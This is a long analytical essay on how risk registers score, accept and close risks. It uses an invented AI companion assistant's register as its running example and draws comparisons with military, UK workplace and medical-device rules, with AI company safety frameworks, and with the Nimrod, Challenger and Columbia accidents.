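Even if the team could measure each harm perfectly, the dialect gap would still be a matter of unfair treatment, and emotional dependence a matter of people losing control of their social lives. Two values are incommensurable if no common unit measures both. A project manager can convert a month's delay into money because the staff cost a known amount per month, but nobody has a way to convert misheard words and lost friendships into the same unit.

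Philosophers use a test to tell incommensurable things from equal ones. Suppose a colleague can't say whether the dialect gap or emotional dependence is worse. If the two were equally bad, even a slight improvement in the dialect gap, such as cutting the error rate for the regional dialect from 9% to 8.9%, would make dependence the worse problem. But she would probably be just as unsure as before, which suggests that she doesn't consider the two equal, even though the register scores both at 12. The test isn't conclusive, since she may hesitate only because she knows too little about either problem.

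People make such comparisons all the time. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* accepts a single matrix for injuries, environmental damage and financial loss, provided that users can express all of them in common units such as money. If there is money for either more dialect recordings or a longer trial, a manager has to choose, and the choice implies some rate of exchange. But I think that choice only shows what she preferred on that day with that budget. Another manager might have chosen differently, so the implied rate isn't a measurement of the two concerns.

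Wall (2011) argues in *The Trouble With Risk Matrices* that a risk score is meaningless unless it includes the decision-maker's preferences. His example is a forecast of what earthquakes will cost a programme over 20 years. A decision-maker who counts any cost above 20 units as a loss finds the risk significant, but if she raises that reference point above about 27.8, the same forecast no longer worries her. In a weapons programme, the department can supply the preferences. For the assistant, the staff psychologist and the head of product would supply different preferences, so Wall's approach would give emotional dependence two scores.

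### How much evidence is enough

Before a team lowers a score, it has to decide that it has seen enough evidence. If engineers cancel 3,000 requests and find no misdirected reply, they can be 95% confident that the leak affects fewer than about one cancelled request in 1,000. The data don't determine whether 95% is the right level of confidence, and a team more worried about a leak would run more tests. Philosophers of science call this problem inductive risk. Anyone who accepts or rejects a claim on incomplete evidence may be wrong, and how much evidence they should require depends partly on how bad each kind of mistake would be.

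Engineers rarely argue about this with the leak, because they all want to prevent it and more tests are inexpensive. With emotional dependence, people can still disagree after they agree on the evidence. Suppose that after the trial, both sides believe there is a 30% chance that the assistant's "I missed you" messages cause users to lose friendships. The company could mistakenly drop harmless messages, which would deprive lonely people of some comfort, or mistakenly keep harmful ones. If the second mistake is *k* times as bad as the first, dropping the messages is better whenever the probability of harm is above 1/(1 + *k*). The psychologist thinks *k* is 4, so her threshold is 20% and she would drop them. The head of product thinks the two mistakes are equally bad, so his threshold is 50% and he would keep them.

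Researchers could avoid taking sides by reporting the 30% and leaving the threshold to whoever makes the decision. This works for the decision, but plotting the risk also requires a rating. On the Department of Defense scale, 30% is a likelihood of 2, so the entry would fall from 12 to 8 before anyone had decided anything about the messages. The people who choose the ratings may also have an interest in the result, and the Ministry of Defence warns that experts who know the matrix may, consciously or not, pick lower estimates to attract less scrutiny from management.

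The trial could also raise the score. If it put the probability of harm at 70%, the likelihood rating would rise to 4 and the score to 16. Users would be no worse off than before, but the line on the chart would go up, and a manager who judged the team by the line's slope would be punishing it for discovering that the risk was higher than estimated.

A plan in which research always lowers the score is also suspect for a mathematical reason. If 50% is an honest estimate today, the possible increases and decreases, weighted by their probability, must cancel out. For example, the trial might have an even chance of moving the estimate to 70% or to 30%, which still averages 50%. So a team can't honestly plan to lower its estimate through research alone, though it can plan to reduce the risk by changing the product.

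Grodzki's example shows how easily this goes wrong. According to his notes, the second step, a small-scale test, showed that the laboratory would still need more test capacity. The team had feared this result, but the score still fell from 0.56 to 0.40 as planned. The Department of Defense guide creates a different problem, because under it a programme treats an event that is certain or nearly certain as an "issue" rather than a risk. If the team followed this rule and charted only risks, it would remove the entry from the chart once it had proof that users were becoming dependent.

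The guide expects some scores to rise. It calls for programmes to review them regularly, mark increases in likelihood with an arrow and record the reasons. A team could also label each change on the chart to show whether the product changed or only the team's knowledge of it.

### Separate charts, ranges and limits

The easiest fix is to draw separate charts for technical risks and value-laden concerns. In the invented register, the technical line would fall by 72% and the value-laden line by 19%, so repairing the leak could no longer hide the lack of progress on dependence. But the second chart would still combine the scores for unfairness, dependence and political influence. Giving each contested entry its own stepped chart makes more sense, and is practical if there are only a few.

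A register may need to rate the parts of severity separately. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA*, a method for assessing how AI systems affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, considers scale, scope and reversibility as well as likelihood. The dialect gap might affect many people mildly and be easy to reverse, while dependence might affect fewer people and be hard to undo. Separate ratings would show readers this difference, which is lost when both concerns are simply scored 12.

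Ranges would show the uncertainty in the scores. The Ministry of Defence suggests error bars in place of single points, and Krisper wants to replace ordinal ratings with measured quantities and probability distributions. If the likelihood of dependence is between 2 and 4 and its severity between 3 and 5, the score could be anything from 6 to 20. Dyoub and Lisi (2025), in *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation*, describe a system for assessing ethical risk in which a case can belong partly to one risk level and partly to the next, so a tiny change in the facts doesn't cause a sudden jump. Human experts still write the rules that turn the facts into a risk level.

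All of these methods deal with uncertainty, but the psychologist and the head of product may disagree without either being unsure. Suppose she rates the severity of dependence at 5 and he rates it at 1. An error bar from 3 to 15 would make both look unsure, and its midpoint would be a score that neither would give. Two points with a name beside each would be more accurate.

A team can also set limits that no gain elsewhere can offset. Without them, benefits can cancel risks. Grodzki's register gives opportunities negative scores, and the possible saving from reusing an old heat shield, at −0.14, exactly cancels the risk that a change to the fuselage will force a redesign. This is harmless when both are sums of money, but in the assistant's register it would let the enjoyment of most users cancel the harm to a few lonely users. The Department of Defense guide already has a similar rule that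 a risk to a key performance requirement should normally come first, even if spending on another risk would bring a better return.

For the assistant, the limit might be a dialect gap of no more than two percentage points, whatever happens to the other entries. This removes the need to compare the gap with anything else, but someone still has to choose the number, and limits can conflict. If one limit protects private conversations from scanning and another requires the company to catch nearly all fraud, there may be no product that meets both. The company would then have to loosen one, which brings back the trade-off the limits were supposed to avoid.

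### Optimising ethical risk by computer

In *Optimizing Ethical Risk Reduction for Medical Intelligent Systems with Constraint Programming*, Brayé, Bricout and colleagues (2025) tried to turn limits like these into a problem a computer can solve. In constraint programming, the user states the rules a solution must obey, and a program called a solver searches for one. The researchers hope this will let experts choose mitigations "with objectivity".

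The method starts with a panel of experts who represent the users and other stakeholders in a medical AI system. They list its risks, estimate how likely and how severe each one is, and set a limit for each ethical requirement, such as transparency or non-discrimination. They also choose whether to average likelihood and severity, multiply them, or multiply the likelihood by the square of the severity. The last formula would also break the tie in the assistant's register, giving the dialect gap 36 and dependence 48. A table of weights from 0 to 1 records how closely each risk is related to each requirement. The weighted average of the risk scores for each requirement must stay within its limit.

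Because mitigation costs money, the solver looks for the highest risk scores that the limits allow, not the lowest. It does this by making the smallest score as large as possible. The panel can then use these scores as targets. Brayé and colleagues tested the method on 810 artificial problems with up to 500 risks and 400 requirements. The best solver usually finished within seconds, although with the squared formula it ran out of time on 4 of the 81 types of problem. The experiment tested speed, using random numbers for the weights and limits, and involved no hospital or patient.

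In real use, the weights would need a basis. Brayé and colleagues define the table of weights themselves and treat it as the same for every medical system, but they don't derive the numbers from evidence. Small changes in the weights can decide whether a product passes. Suppose the assistant has a limit of 10 for users' autonomy, and the relevant risks are dependence at 12 and political steering at 8. With equal weights, the average is exactly 10 and the assistant passes. Halving the weight of political steering raises the average to 10.7, and the assistant fails.

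A worse flaw of averages is that they let low scores offset high ones, which a limit ought to prevent. If the team adds a trivial third concern about autonomy, with a score of 2 and full weight, the average drops to 7.3 and the assistant passes easily, though nothing about it has improved.

The solver maximises the smallest score, and the weights don't affect how high that score can go. A weighted average can't be smaller than the smallest score in it, so the smallest score can't exceed the strictest limit. Giving every risk the highest available score within that limit satisfies all the requirements. The answer to the basic problem is therefore the strictest limit, rounded down to an available score, which can be found without a solver. The weights start to matter when experts fix some of the scores or add further rules. In both cases, people make the ethical judgements when they set the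 limits and weights, before the solver runs.

### Counting what is still open

A team could count its open entries instead of adding their scores. Counting is arithmetically valid, and managers already do it. The Department of Defense guide includes a sample summary of 80 risks (14 high, 29 moderate and 37 low), and Grodzki's project report includes a count of overdue risks. In the assistant's register, the total score fell 58% over six months, but there were five open entries at the start and five at the end, including the one that the policy team now has.

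Counts are easy to manipulate. A team can close ten trivial entries and leave the serious one open, or merge two entries into one. It can also split an entry, which the Ministry of Defence calls "accident splitting", warning that each part will appear to carry less risk than the whole. If the team split dependence into "sees friends less" and "can't stop using it", each scored 2 × 4, the total would rise from 12 to 16, but both parts might drop out of the top ten.

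The age of an entry is harder to disguise, as long as the entry keeps its original date when someone renames, splits or transfers it. But an old entry isn't always a neglected one, since a trial takes months and some disagreements about values never end. If managers push for a low average age, the team will be tempted to close those entries early. It would help to print the date of the next decision beside the age. A manager can act on "Emotional dependence: open for seven months, trial results in, decision nine days overdue" more easily than on a score of 12.

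## Who may accept the risk that remains

In the invented example, the safety director has until 31 July to decide whether companion mode may keep telling absent users that the assistant missed them. If she allows it, she accepts whatever risk of dependence the trial hasn't ruled out. Her company can make signing the risk acceptance part of her job, but it is less clear that it can give her the right to decide how many users' friendships are worth risking, because those friendships don't belong to it.

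### Acceptance in weapons, workplaces and medicine

In the American military, the size of a risk determines who may accept it. The current safety standard is MIL-STD-882E, and AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* dates its latest version to 27 September 2023. A separate Department of Defense instruction sets out who may accept each level of risk. Under its January 2015 text, a programme manager may accept low and medium risks, the executive who oversees a group of programmes may accept serious risks, and the top acquisition official of a service such as the Army may accept high risks.

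The people exposed to the risk also have an indirect say. A "user representative" must formally agree before anyone accepts a serious or high risk, according to the clause quoted in AcqNotes' *Element 7 Accept Risk and Document*. The representative is a military command rather than a soldier, and the standard requires someone of equal standing to the official who accepts the risk, so that the official can't order them to agree. If accident reports or users' feedback later show that the risk is higher or lower than people thought, someone must accept it again at its revised level.

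British employers must keep risks "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The classic statement of the rule comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner who died when the side of an underground road collapsed. Lord Justice Asquith said employers must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. They may stop reducing the risk only when that sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to it. Under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, an employer accused of doing too little has to prove that doing more wasn't reasonably practicable.

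Suppose a machine has a 1 in 2,000 chance each year of killing its operator and will run for 20 years. A guard that removed the danger would prevent 0.01 deaths on average, which is worth £20,000 if preventing a death is valued at £2 million. An ordinary cost-benefit test would reject a guard costing £50,000. The law sets no exact ratio for gross disproportion, but under ALARP the employer would probably have to buy that guard, because it costs only two and a half times the benefit. The employer probably wouldn't have to buy one costing £1 million, which is 50 times the benefit.

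The regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, added upper limits in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). It suggested that a worker should rarely face a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000. For members of the public who have a risk imposed on them in the wider interest of society, it suggested a limit ten times stricter, 1 in 10,000.

Makers of medical devices follow ISO 14971, an international standard whose third edition appeared in December 2019. Top management sets a policy for deciding which risks are acceptable, and each product's plan includes criteria based on that policy. If a residual risk doesn't meet the criteria and no further control is practicable, the manufacturer may still accept it by showing that the medical benefits outweigh it. For example, an implanted defibrillator sometimes gives a patient a painful shock he didn't need, but it can also stop a fatal heart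 rhythm, so the same patient bears the risk and may benefit. The manufacturer can't count its own commercial advantage as a benefit. It also has to weigh all the remaining risks together, tell users about the significant ones, and reconsider its judgement if experience with the device undermines it.

In all these cases, other people have settled much of the question of what risk is acceptable before anyone signs. A British factory manager applies a test of gross disproportion that others set, and an American programme manager can't give himself the authority to accept high risks. ISO 14971 lets the manufacturer set the criteria, but regulators or their inspectors check the file before the riskier devices go on sale.

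### How AI companies accept a risk

AI companies publish their own acceptance procedures. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) describes how the company meets Californian and European rules on its most capable models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* requires the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still current when Anthropic last updated its policy page on 2 December. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is at version 3.1. Companies can use a voluntary EU code to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. The relevant chapter is the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI (GPAI).

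| | Who prepares the case | Who advises | Who decides | What goes on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Staff, from tests and expert attacks on the model | An internal Safety Advisory Group, and outside experts where appropriate | The chief executive or a delegate | A justification, and the conditions under which it may lapse |
| Anthropic | In-house specialists | Colleagues, and usually trusted outsiders | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The remaining risk, the benefits said to justify it, and departures from the last report |
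| Google DeepMind | Staff, from early-warning tests | Internal and external experts as needed | An "appropriate governance function" | An assessment of residual risk, with a safety case for the most dangerous capabilities |
| *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* | The company | Independent evaluators, with exceptions | Whoever the company's own procedures name | A report to the EU's AI Office |

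The OpenAI entry under "who decides" comes from a companion document, the Preparedness Framework. In its April 2025 edition, the chief executive or his designee accepts the residual risk, and the board may reverse the decision. As a precaution, OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a danger threshold when it had no direct evidence that they had but couldn't rule it out. If the residual risk is too high, the company has to add safeguards before deploying the model.

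The written justification is especially useful for a value-laden concern because it has to state the foreseeable conditions under which it may no longer hold. OpenAI gives three examples of events that could lead it to update its report on a model: further training that materially changes what the model can do, a new use that materially increases the risk, and a serious incident. A company could also list changes in how the risk is judged, such as a court ruling or a finding that most users object.

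At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, normally approve a Risk Report by themselves. They then send it with the internal feedback to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who choose some of the company's directors. Under an unusual rule, the board and the trust must also explicitly approve the report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, meaning that other companies' models create much of the danger anyway. Unlike the military, which requires higher approval for larger risks, Anthropic requires it when the case relies on an argument that a company under competitive pressure might find too convenient.

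Google DeepMind uses the same kind of argument without that safeguard. Its assessors may take into account that a rival's public model has the same dangerous capability and weaker protections. Google DeepMind promises clearly defined responsibilities in its framework but doesn't name the person or committee that makes the final decision. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) described an earlier version as adding "explicit determinations of risk acceptability". These determinations may well be explicit inside Google, but an outsider who disagreed with one wouldn't know whom to ask.

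On paper, Anthropic has the strongest outside review. Reviewers may have no financial interest in the company and no close personal ties to its people. They see a nearly unredacted Risk Report, and the company asks them to publish their disagreements within 30 days. However, they can't stop a release, and the review is compulsory only if the trust asks for it, or if a report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research and the public version leaves out important information. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI says the reports make the company more transparent but still rely largely on self-reporting.

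Self-reporting can still reveal awkward facts. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has sections on the limits of its argument and on the review before internal deployment. It also includes a review of the assessment by Claude, the company's model, which might catch errors but is hardly independent. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that the company disclosed that the filters had been off for those chats, over 11 months, and downgraded its verdict from February. Accepting a risk assumes that certain safeguards are running, and the policy's requirement to report departures from earlier descriptions gives the company a regular occasion to check that they are.

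Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security*, a company may proceed only if it finds each serious risk and the overall risk acceptable, with a safety margin for errors in its tests and failures of its safeguards. It must report to the AI Office why it found the risks acceptable, what would overturn that reasoning, and whether anyone outside the company influenced the decision. For its most capable models, it must also update the report at least every six months, unless, for example, the model hasn't changed. The provisions on responsibility, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, offer one way to keep the decision impartial, by barring the executive who monitors a risk from also running research or product development, though the executives who own the risk may do so.

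Even so, the company both writes and applies the criteria. The AI Office sees the reasoning, but the Code sets no limit like the British regulator's 1 in 10,000.

### What changes when the risk is value-laden

Emotional dependence would probably never reach any of these signatories. The harms OpenAI treats as severe include incidents that kill more than 50 people or cost over $1 billion. Google DeepMind considers a model acceptable for the purposes of its framework if the model reaches none of the listed capability levels, and the company handles other risks through other policies.

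The closest listed risk is harmful manipulation, which mainly means large-scale attempts to change what people believe or do. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* requires companies to define measurable tiers for it, based on what a model can do. OpenAI describes tiers for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation, where it calls its approach exploratory. A manager asked to accept this risk therefore has no published tier to compare it with. OpenAI's public document is a summary, so the full version may contain more.

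So a product manager might end up accepting the risk of dependence, or nobody might. Suppose the assistant's company copies the military and lets product managers accept risks that score below 10, while the safety director handles the rest. The score is likelihood times severity, and the likelihood of dependence is 3. The head of product rates its severity at 1, for a score of 3, so the decision goes to one of his own staff. The psychologist rates it at 5, for a score of 15, so the decision goes to the safety director. Whoever settles the severity rating therefore also determines who may accept the risk. It would be better to send an entry to the more senior person whenever informed colleagues disagree about its severity, whatever the score.

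Seniority helps because a senior person is in a position to reject a profitable feature, but it doesn't bring moral expertise. A chief executive knows more than a product manager about the company's finances, but not about whether it is wrong to tell a lonely man that a program missed him.

An employer also can't delegate authority it doesn't have. A manager who accepts a 10% risk of destroying a £100,000 test rig is risking her employer's property, and the employer can authorise that. If the safety director accepts the risk from the messages, the losses fall on users who live alone and on their friends. The company can give her authority over what its product does, but it has no authority to decide for users how much companionship from a program is worth losing a friendship.

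### Consent and fair shares of risk

Sven Ove Hansson, a Swedish philosopher, has developed this objection into a general account of when one person may expose another to risk. In ordinary risk analysis, a risk is acceptable if the expected gains, added up across everyone affected, outweigh the expected losses. Suppose the messages give 10,000 users a little pleasure and lead 50 users to lose a close friend. With enough pleased users, the gains will outweigh the losses, however bad the loss is for the 50. Those 50 could fairly ask why strangers' pleasure should make up for their loss.

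Hansson (2003), in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance*, starts from a presumption that everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others. Taken strictly, this would forbid driving, because every driver puts pedestrians at some risk. He therefore makes an exception for risks that belong to a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. A pedestrian, for example, benefits from ambulances and deliveries, and may drive a car herself. The system must benefit her individually, not just people on average.

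A user who enjoys the messages might pass this test. Her friends do badly on it because they may lose her company, get nothing from the messages, and impose no similar risk on anyone else.

Hermansson and Hansson (2007), in *A Three-Party Model Tool for Ethical Risk Analysis*, turned such worries into questions about a particular decision, such as whether the person who decides profits from other people's exposure, whether those exposed have the relevant information and a say, and whether compensation could make an unfair distribution less unfair. The register fields for who decides, who gains and who is exposed make these questions easy to ask. In the case of the messages, the company does profit from other people's exposure.

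Hansson argued in *Informed Consent Out of Context* (2006) that asking for consent, as doctors do before an operation, fits badly where one decision affects many people. If everyone near a planned railway had to consent, one objector could stop it. A patient also consents only to the options a doctor has decided to offer. Companion mode avoids the veto problem because each user can switch the messages on or off for herself. Her friends have no such choice, though, and her own consent counts for less if the messages make her dependent.

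Critics doubt that this approach can avoid the weighing it was meant to restrain. Barbara Fried, a legal scholar, argues in *Facing Up to Scarcity* (2020) that nearly everything people do puts others at some risk, so anyone who takes rights against risk seriously must either forbid almost everything or set a limit on how much risk is acceptable. Setting a limit means trading some people's interests against others'. Hansson's exception has a related weakness, because the result depends on how the company describes the "system". AI products in general may benefit nearly everyone, but these messages don't benefit the users' friends at all. The company would be tempted to choose the broader description.

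Fried's objection is persuasive against anyone who hopes to avoid trade-offs, but Hansson's questions still apply. A company can weigh gains against losses and still check whether the same people keep losing. It can also give extra weight to people who never chose the risk, as the British regulator does, and exclude its own income from the benefits, as a maker of defibrillators must.

### Someone has to decide

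The practical reply is that the messages will either go out or not, whatever philosophers think of the safety director's authority. If nobody signs, the setting an engineer last left in the software determines whether they go out. Refusing the risk also does harm, since some lonely users would lose a comfort they value. Cass Sunstein argues more generally in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that steps taken to avoid one risk often create another, so a rule of always avoiding risk gives no guidance.

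Having a named person accept the remaining risk is better than leaving it to a forgotten setting. She has to read the case for accepting it, colleagues who disagree know whom to persuade, and a journalist or a court can later ask her why she signed. These advantages hold even if she is wrong or has no special moral standing.

But a signature can also end a discussion that ought to continue. "The risk has been accepted" sounds like an answer to the psychologist, but it only means that someone overruled her. The form can make this clearer by having the director sign a statement such as "I have decided that we will send these messages until 31 January, for the following reasons." The director has the authority to decide what the company will do and to take responsibility for it, but not to declare "This risk is acceptable", which is a moral judgment on behalf of everyone affected.

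### The acceptance form

In the invented trial, volunteers who got the messages met friends 2.8 times a week, compared with 3.0 for those who didn't. The difference could be due to chance, since the plausible range runs from 0.5 fewer meetings a week to 0.1 more. The psychologist and the head of product had committed to acting on a clear result, but neither had said what they would do about an unclear one, which was a gap in the original entry. Both now put the chance of harm at 30%.

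This is the form that the safety director signs.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | I have decided that companion mode may tell absent users it missed them, but only adults who switch the messages on. They are off by default. Anyone who tells the assistant that they want to use it less stops getting them. |
| Risk that remains | A 30% chance that the messages cost some users friendships. The trial can't rule out a loss of one meeting a fortnight. |
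| Why we aren't doing more | A plain reminder would cost us almost nothing and would remove most of the worry. Users at the hearing said that it would also remove the comfort. |
| Benefits counted | Comfort that users report. We have not counted subscription income. |
| Weight given to each mistake | I treat keeping harmful messages as twice as bad as dropping harmless ones, so I would drop them if the chance of harm were above 33%. The psychologist's threshold is 20% and the head of product's is 50%. |
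| Agreement of those exposed | A panel of eight users, two former users and two relatives of users. Eight agreed and four objected. Without a majority, the messages would have stayed off. |
| Dissent | The psychologist: "The program misses nobody. People who switch this on are the ones most easily exploited, so their consent doesn't make it right." |
| Signatory | The safety director, 31 July |
| Expiry | 31 January. The messages stop on that day unless someone signs a new form. |
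| Reopen earlier if | New evidence puts the chance of harm above 33%; we change the wording of the messages or the model behind them; companion mode becomes available to under-18s; a regulator or court rules on similar messages; or the signatory's pay comes to depend on usage. |

Several rows are based on the older procedures. The panel has the same role as the military's user representative, the row on doing more comes from ALARP, and the exclusion of income comes from ISO 14971. Under ALARP, the director might have failed to justify accepting the risk, because the alternative costs the company almost nothing and her only defence is that users who like the messages would bear the sacrifice.

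The row on weights shows that the decision was close. The estimate is 30% and her threshold is 33%, so a slightly more cautious director would have decided the other way on the same evidence. Without that row, a reader might think the trial had shown the messages were safe.

The panel's vote is weaker than it looks because eight of its 12 members still use companion mode, and people who dislike the messages are more likely to have stopped using it. A majority also cannot consent for the four members who objected, or for friends who have never heard of the panel. Still, the vote gives some of the people exposed to the risk the power to block the decision, which is more than the AI companies' published procedures give them. The *AI Act Documents* text lists community consultation only as a method a company may use to gather information.

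The expiry date works because the messages stop if nobody acts. If they continued by default, a busy director could let the date pass, and a decision meant to last six months would become permanent. She might still renew it without thinking, so the company could require at least one new piece of evidence for each renewal.

Her signature also meets the entry's condition for closing. From 31 July the concern is no longer listed as open, and nobody has to look at it for six months unless one of the conditions for reopening occurs. The head of user research remains the owner and checks every month whether any of them has occurred.

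## How hazard logs close entries, and how unresolved ones disappear

The entry on emotional dependence left the list of open concerns when the safety director signed the acceptance form on 31 July, although she still put the chance of harm at 30%. Suppose that on the same day engineers finished rebuilding the store that caused the data leak and showed that the leak could no longer happen. A summary of the register would mark both entries "closed", and a reader couldn't tell from that label whether either danger had gone.

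### Seven ways off the open list

An entry can stop being open in at least seven ways. The examples come from the assistant's invented register.

| What happens to the entry | Example | What a later reader needs to find |
|---|---|---|
| Mitigated with evidence | Engineers give each user a separate store, and no test reproduces the data leak. | The change, the test results and who checked them |
| Accepted | The safety director allows the "I missed you" messages until 31 January. | A signature, reasons, any dissent and an expiry date |
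| Transferred | The policy team takes over the entry on political steering. | The new owner's name and the number of the new entry |
| Merged | The team folds "sees friends less" into "overuse". | Every part of the old concern, still visible in the surviving entry |
| Reclassified | The team relabels the dialect gap as a quality issue. | The facts or arguments behind the new label |
| Lapsed | The owner leaves, and the review date passes unnoticed. | The missed date, and someone to pick the entry up |
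| Deleted | Someone removes "training may cause the model distress" as too silly to keep. | The entry itself, which has gone |

Only mitigation requires anyone to make the product safer. Acceptance can be just as legitimate if the right person made the decision and gave reasons. Transfers and mergers are routine and do no harm if the concern stays on record, and a team may be right to reclassify an entry that it first rated too high. But a lapsed entry closes without anyone deciding to close it, and a deleted entry leaves no record of who decided to remove it.

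The UK Ministry of Defence doesn't allow teams to delete hazards from the log, so they mark a hazard that no longer matters as "out of scope" or "not considered credible" and give a justification. Teams should also keep a hazard open until someone confirms that every mitigation is in place. This matters when the safeguard is an operating procedure, because the operators may not write it until long after the designers have promised it. Only the log's administrator may add, edit or close entries, but everyone else can read them.

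If the entry about distress had stayed in the log as "not considered credible", a future employee who had read new research on AI welfare could find it, see how thin the justification was and ask for a review. The label is still flawed for value-laden concerns because it omits who judged them not credible. "Out of scope" is also easy to abuse, because whoever defines the scope can exclude the concern.

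The ministry's rule on transfers is looser. If a hazard belongs to another project, the team tells the person in charge of that project and records that it did so. The team can comply without learning whether the other project opened its own entry.

### Nimrod: open hazards in a finished safety case

An accurate log is no use if the people who rely on it don't read it. On 2 September 2006, Royal Air Force Nimrod XV230, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, led the independent inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). According to its executive summary, reproduced in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and reached a very hot air duct. The danger had built up over 20 years, as the makers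 fitted the duct in about 1969, extended it in about 1979 and added permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989.

The aircraft's recent safety case should have caught this. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases, a Ministry of Defence project team did the third, and the defence technology company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. The work cost £400,000, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*.

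BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The two groups overlap, since hazard H73, a catastrophic fire at the hot duct, carried both labels. Many of these entries contained only a vague recommendation for further work. Haddon-Cave found that at the handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the misleading impression that it had finished the task and deliberately didn't disclose how many hazards remained. The ministry's team signed off the work without reading the reports carefully, and QinetiQ did so without reading any of them. In a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), Haddon-Cave recalled that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session. BAE Systems (2009) accepted full responsibility for its failings and apologised.

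Until then, H73's labels were correct, because the hazard was open and nobody had assessed it properly. The ministry's team then worked through the remaining hazards and rated H73 "Tolerable", on a basis that Haddon-Cave called "manifestly inadequate, flawed and unrealistic". This was worse than leaving the entry open, because an open fire hazard might have worried the next reader.

In November 2004 a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, which Haddon-Cave thought should have been a warning. But those involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, and they treated the safety case as paperwork. The air and ground crews, who knew most about the aircraft, took no part in writing the safety case, and very few knew that it existed. Haddon-Cave nevertheless rejected a coroner's remark that the ministry had a "cavalier approach to safety". He blamed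 its structure, culture and procedures rather than indifference among its staff.

### Challenger: closed on request

NASA's problem-tracking system held several entries on damage to the rubber seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets. On 23 January 1986, staff marked them closed. Five days later, a seal failed during the launch of the shuttle Challenger, and all seven astronauts died. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reconstructed how staff came to close the entries.

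Each booster was a stack of steel segments made by a contractor, Morton Thiokol. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments against hot gas, with the second as a backup for the first. Tests in 1977 showed that the joint bent open under pressure, which could leave the second ring unable to seal. In December 1982 NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, reclassified the joint as one that had no reliable backup and could kill the crew if it failed. The shuttle program's rules required a backup, so NASA waived them for this joint in March 1983, less than a week before the next flight. Most problem reports went on listing the joint as having a backup, and the tracking system still did so five weeks after the accident.

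In April 1985 the damage got much worse. The first ring in one of the nozzle joints never sealed, and hot gas eroded it by 0.171 inches, although a recent model had predicted a maximum of 0.070. The second ring held, but the gas damaged it too. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, imposed a "launch constraint", a formal bar on flying until engineers resolved the problem or had good reason to think it wouldn't recur on the next flight. He then waived it for six flights in a row. NASA's rules required Marshall to tell senior shuttle managers in Houston and Washington about the constraint, but it never did. The Presidential Commission found no record of a constraint or a waiver for Challenger's last flight.

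According to Thiokol's Brian Russell, Marshall's director of engineering wanted old problems closed in December 1985, particularly those open for six months or more. Russell wrote a memo with 17 reasons for closing the O-ring entries. Thiokol then wrote to NASA, acknowledging that a full solution was some time away and enclosing the plan for finding one. At a hearing, the chairman asked Russell why he would close a problem he was still trying to fix. "Because I was asked to do it," he answered. Another commissioner concluded that somebody didn't want the bother of reviewing the problem before every flight.

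Mulloy and a colleague testified that they had rejected Thiokol's request to close the entries, and that the staff who ran the tracking system had marked them closed by mistake after Thiokol's letter arrived. If so, nobody decided to close the entries. Reviewers used the list of open problems to check that managers had dealt with each one before a flight. Because the entries were marked closed, nobody raised the launch constraint at Challenger's review.

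Leaving the entries open might not have stopped the launch, since Mulloy had already waived the constraint six times while they were open. The night before the launch, Thiokol's engineers warned Marshall directly that the cold could stiffen the rings, but company executives and Marshall's managers rejected calls for a delay, according to *Power to Explore*, a history of the center.

A complete record would probably have helped the engineers more. That night, managers compared the temperatures of flights with damaged rings and saw no pattern. When the Presidential Commission added the flights without damage, the pattern was obvious. Three of the 20 flights with joints at 66°F or warmer had damage, compared with all four at 63°F or colder. Challenger's joints were at about 31°F. The comparison depends on the flights without damage, which nobody would have thought worth keeping on a list of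 problems. This is another reason for the no-deletion rule.

### Columbia: repairing the damage and leaving the cause

On 16 January 2003 a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank of another shuttle, Columbia, during launch and pierced the left wing. The shuttle broke up on its return to Earth, and again seven astronauts died. Design rules prohibited the tank from shedding such debris, but foam loss was visible on 65 of the 79 missions with available photographs, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003).

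Some of the largest pieces came from a foam ramp near the front of the tank. When a 19-by-12-inch piece came off in 1983, NASA opened an entry for the anomaly, and a team had to resolve the problem or prove it was harmless before the next launch. Technicians repaired the damaged heat-shield tiles, and managers closed the entry. The closure documents described the repairs, but the papers for the next flight didn't mention correcting the cause, the loss of foam. NASA had repaired the harm without removing the hazard. An AI company would do the same if it closed the entry on dependence after refunding the users who complained.

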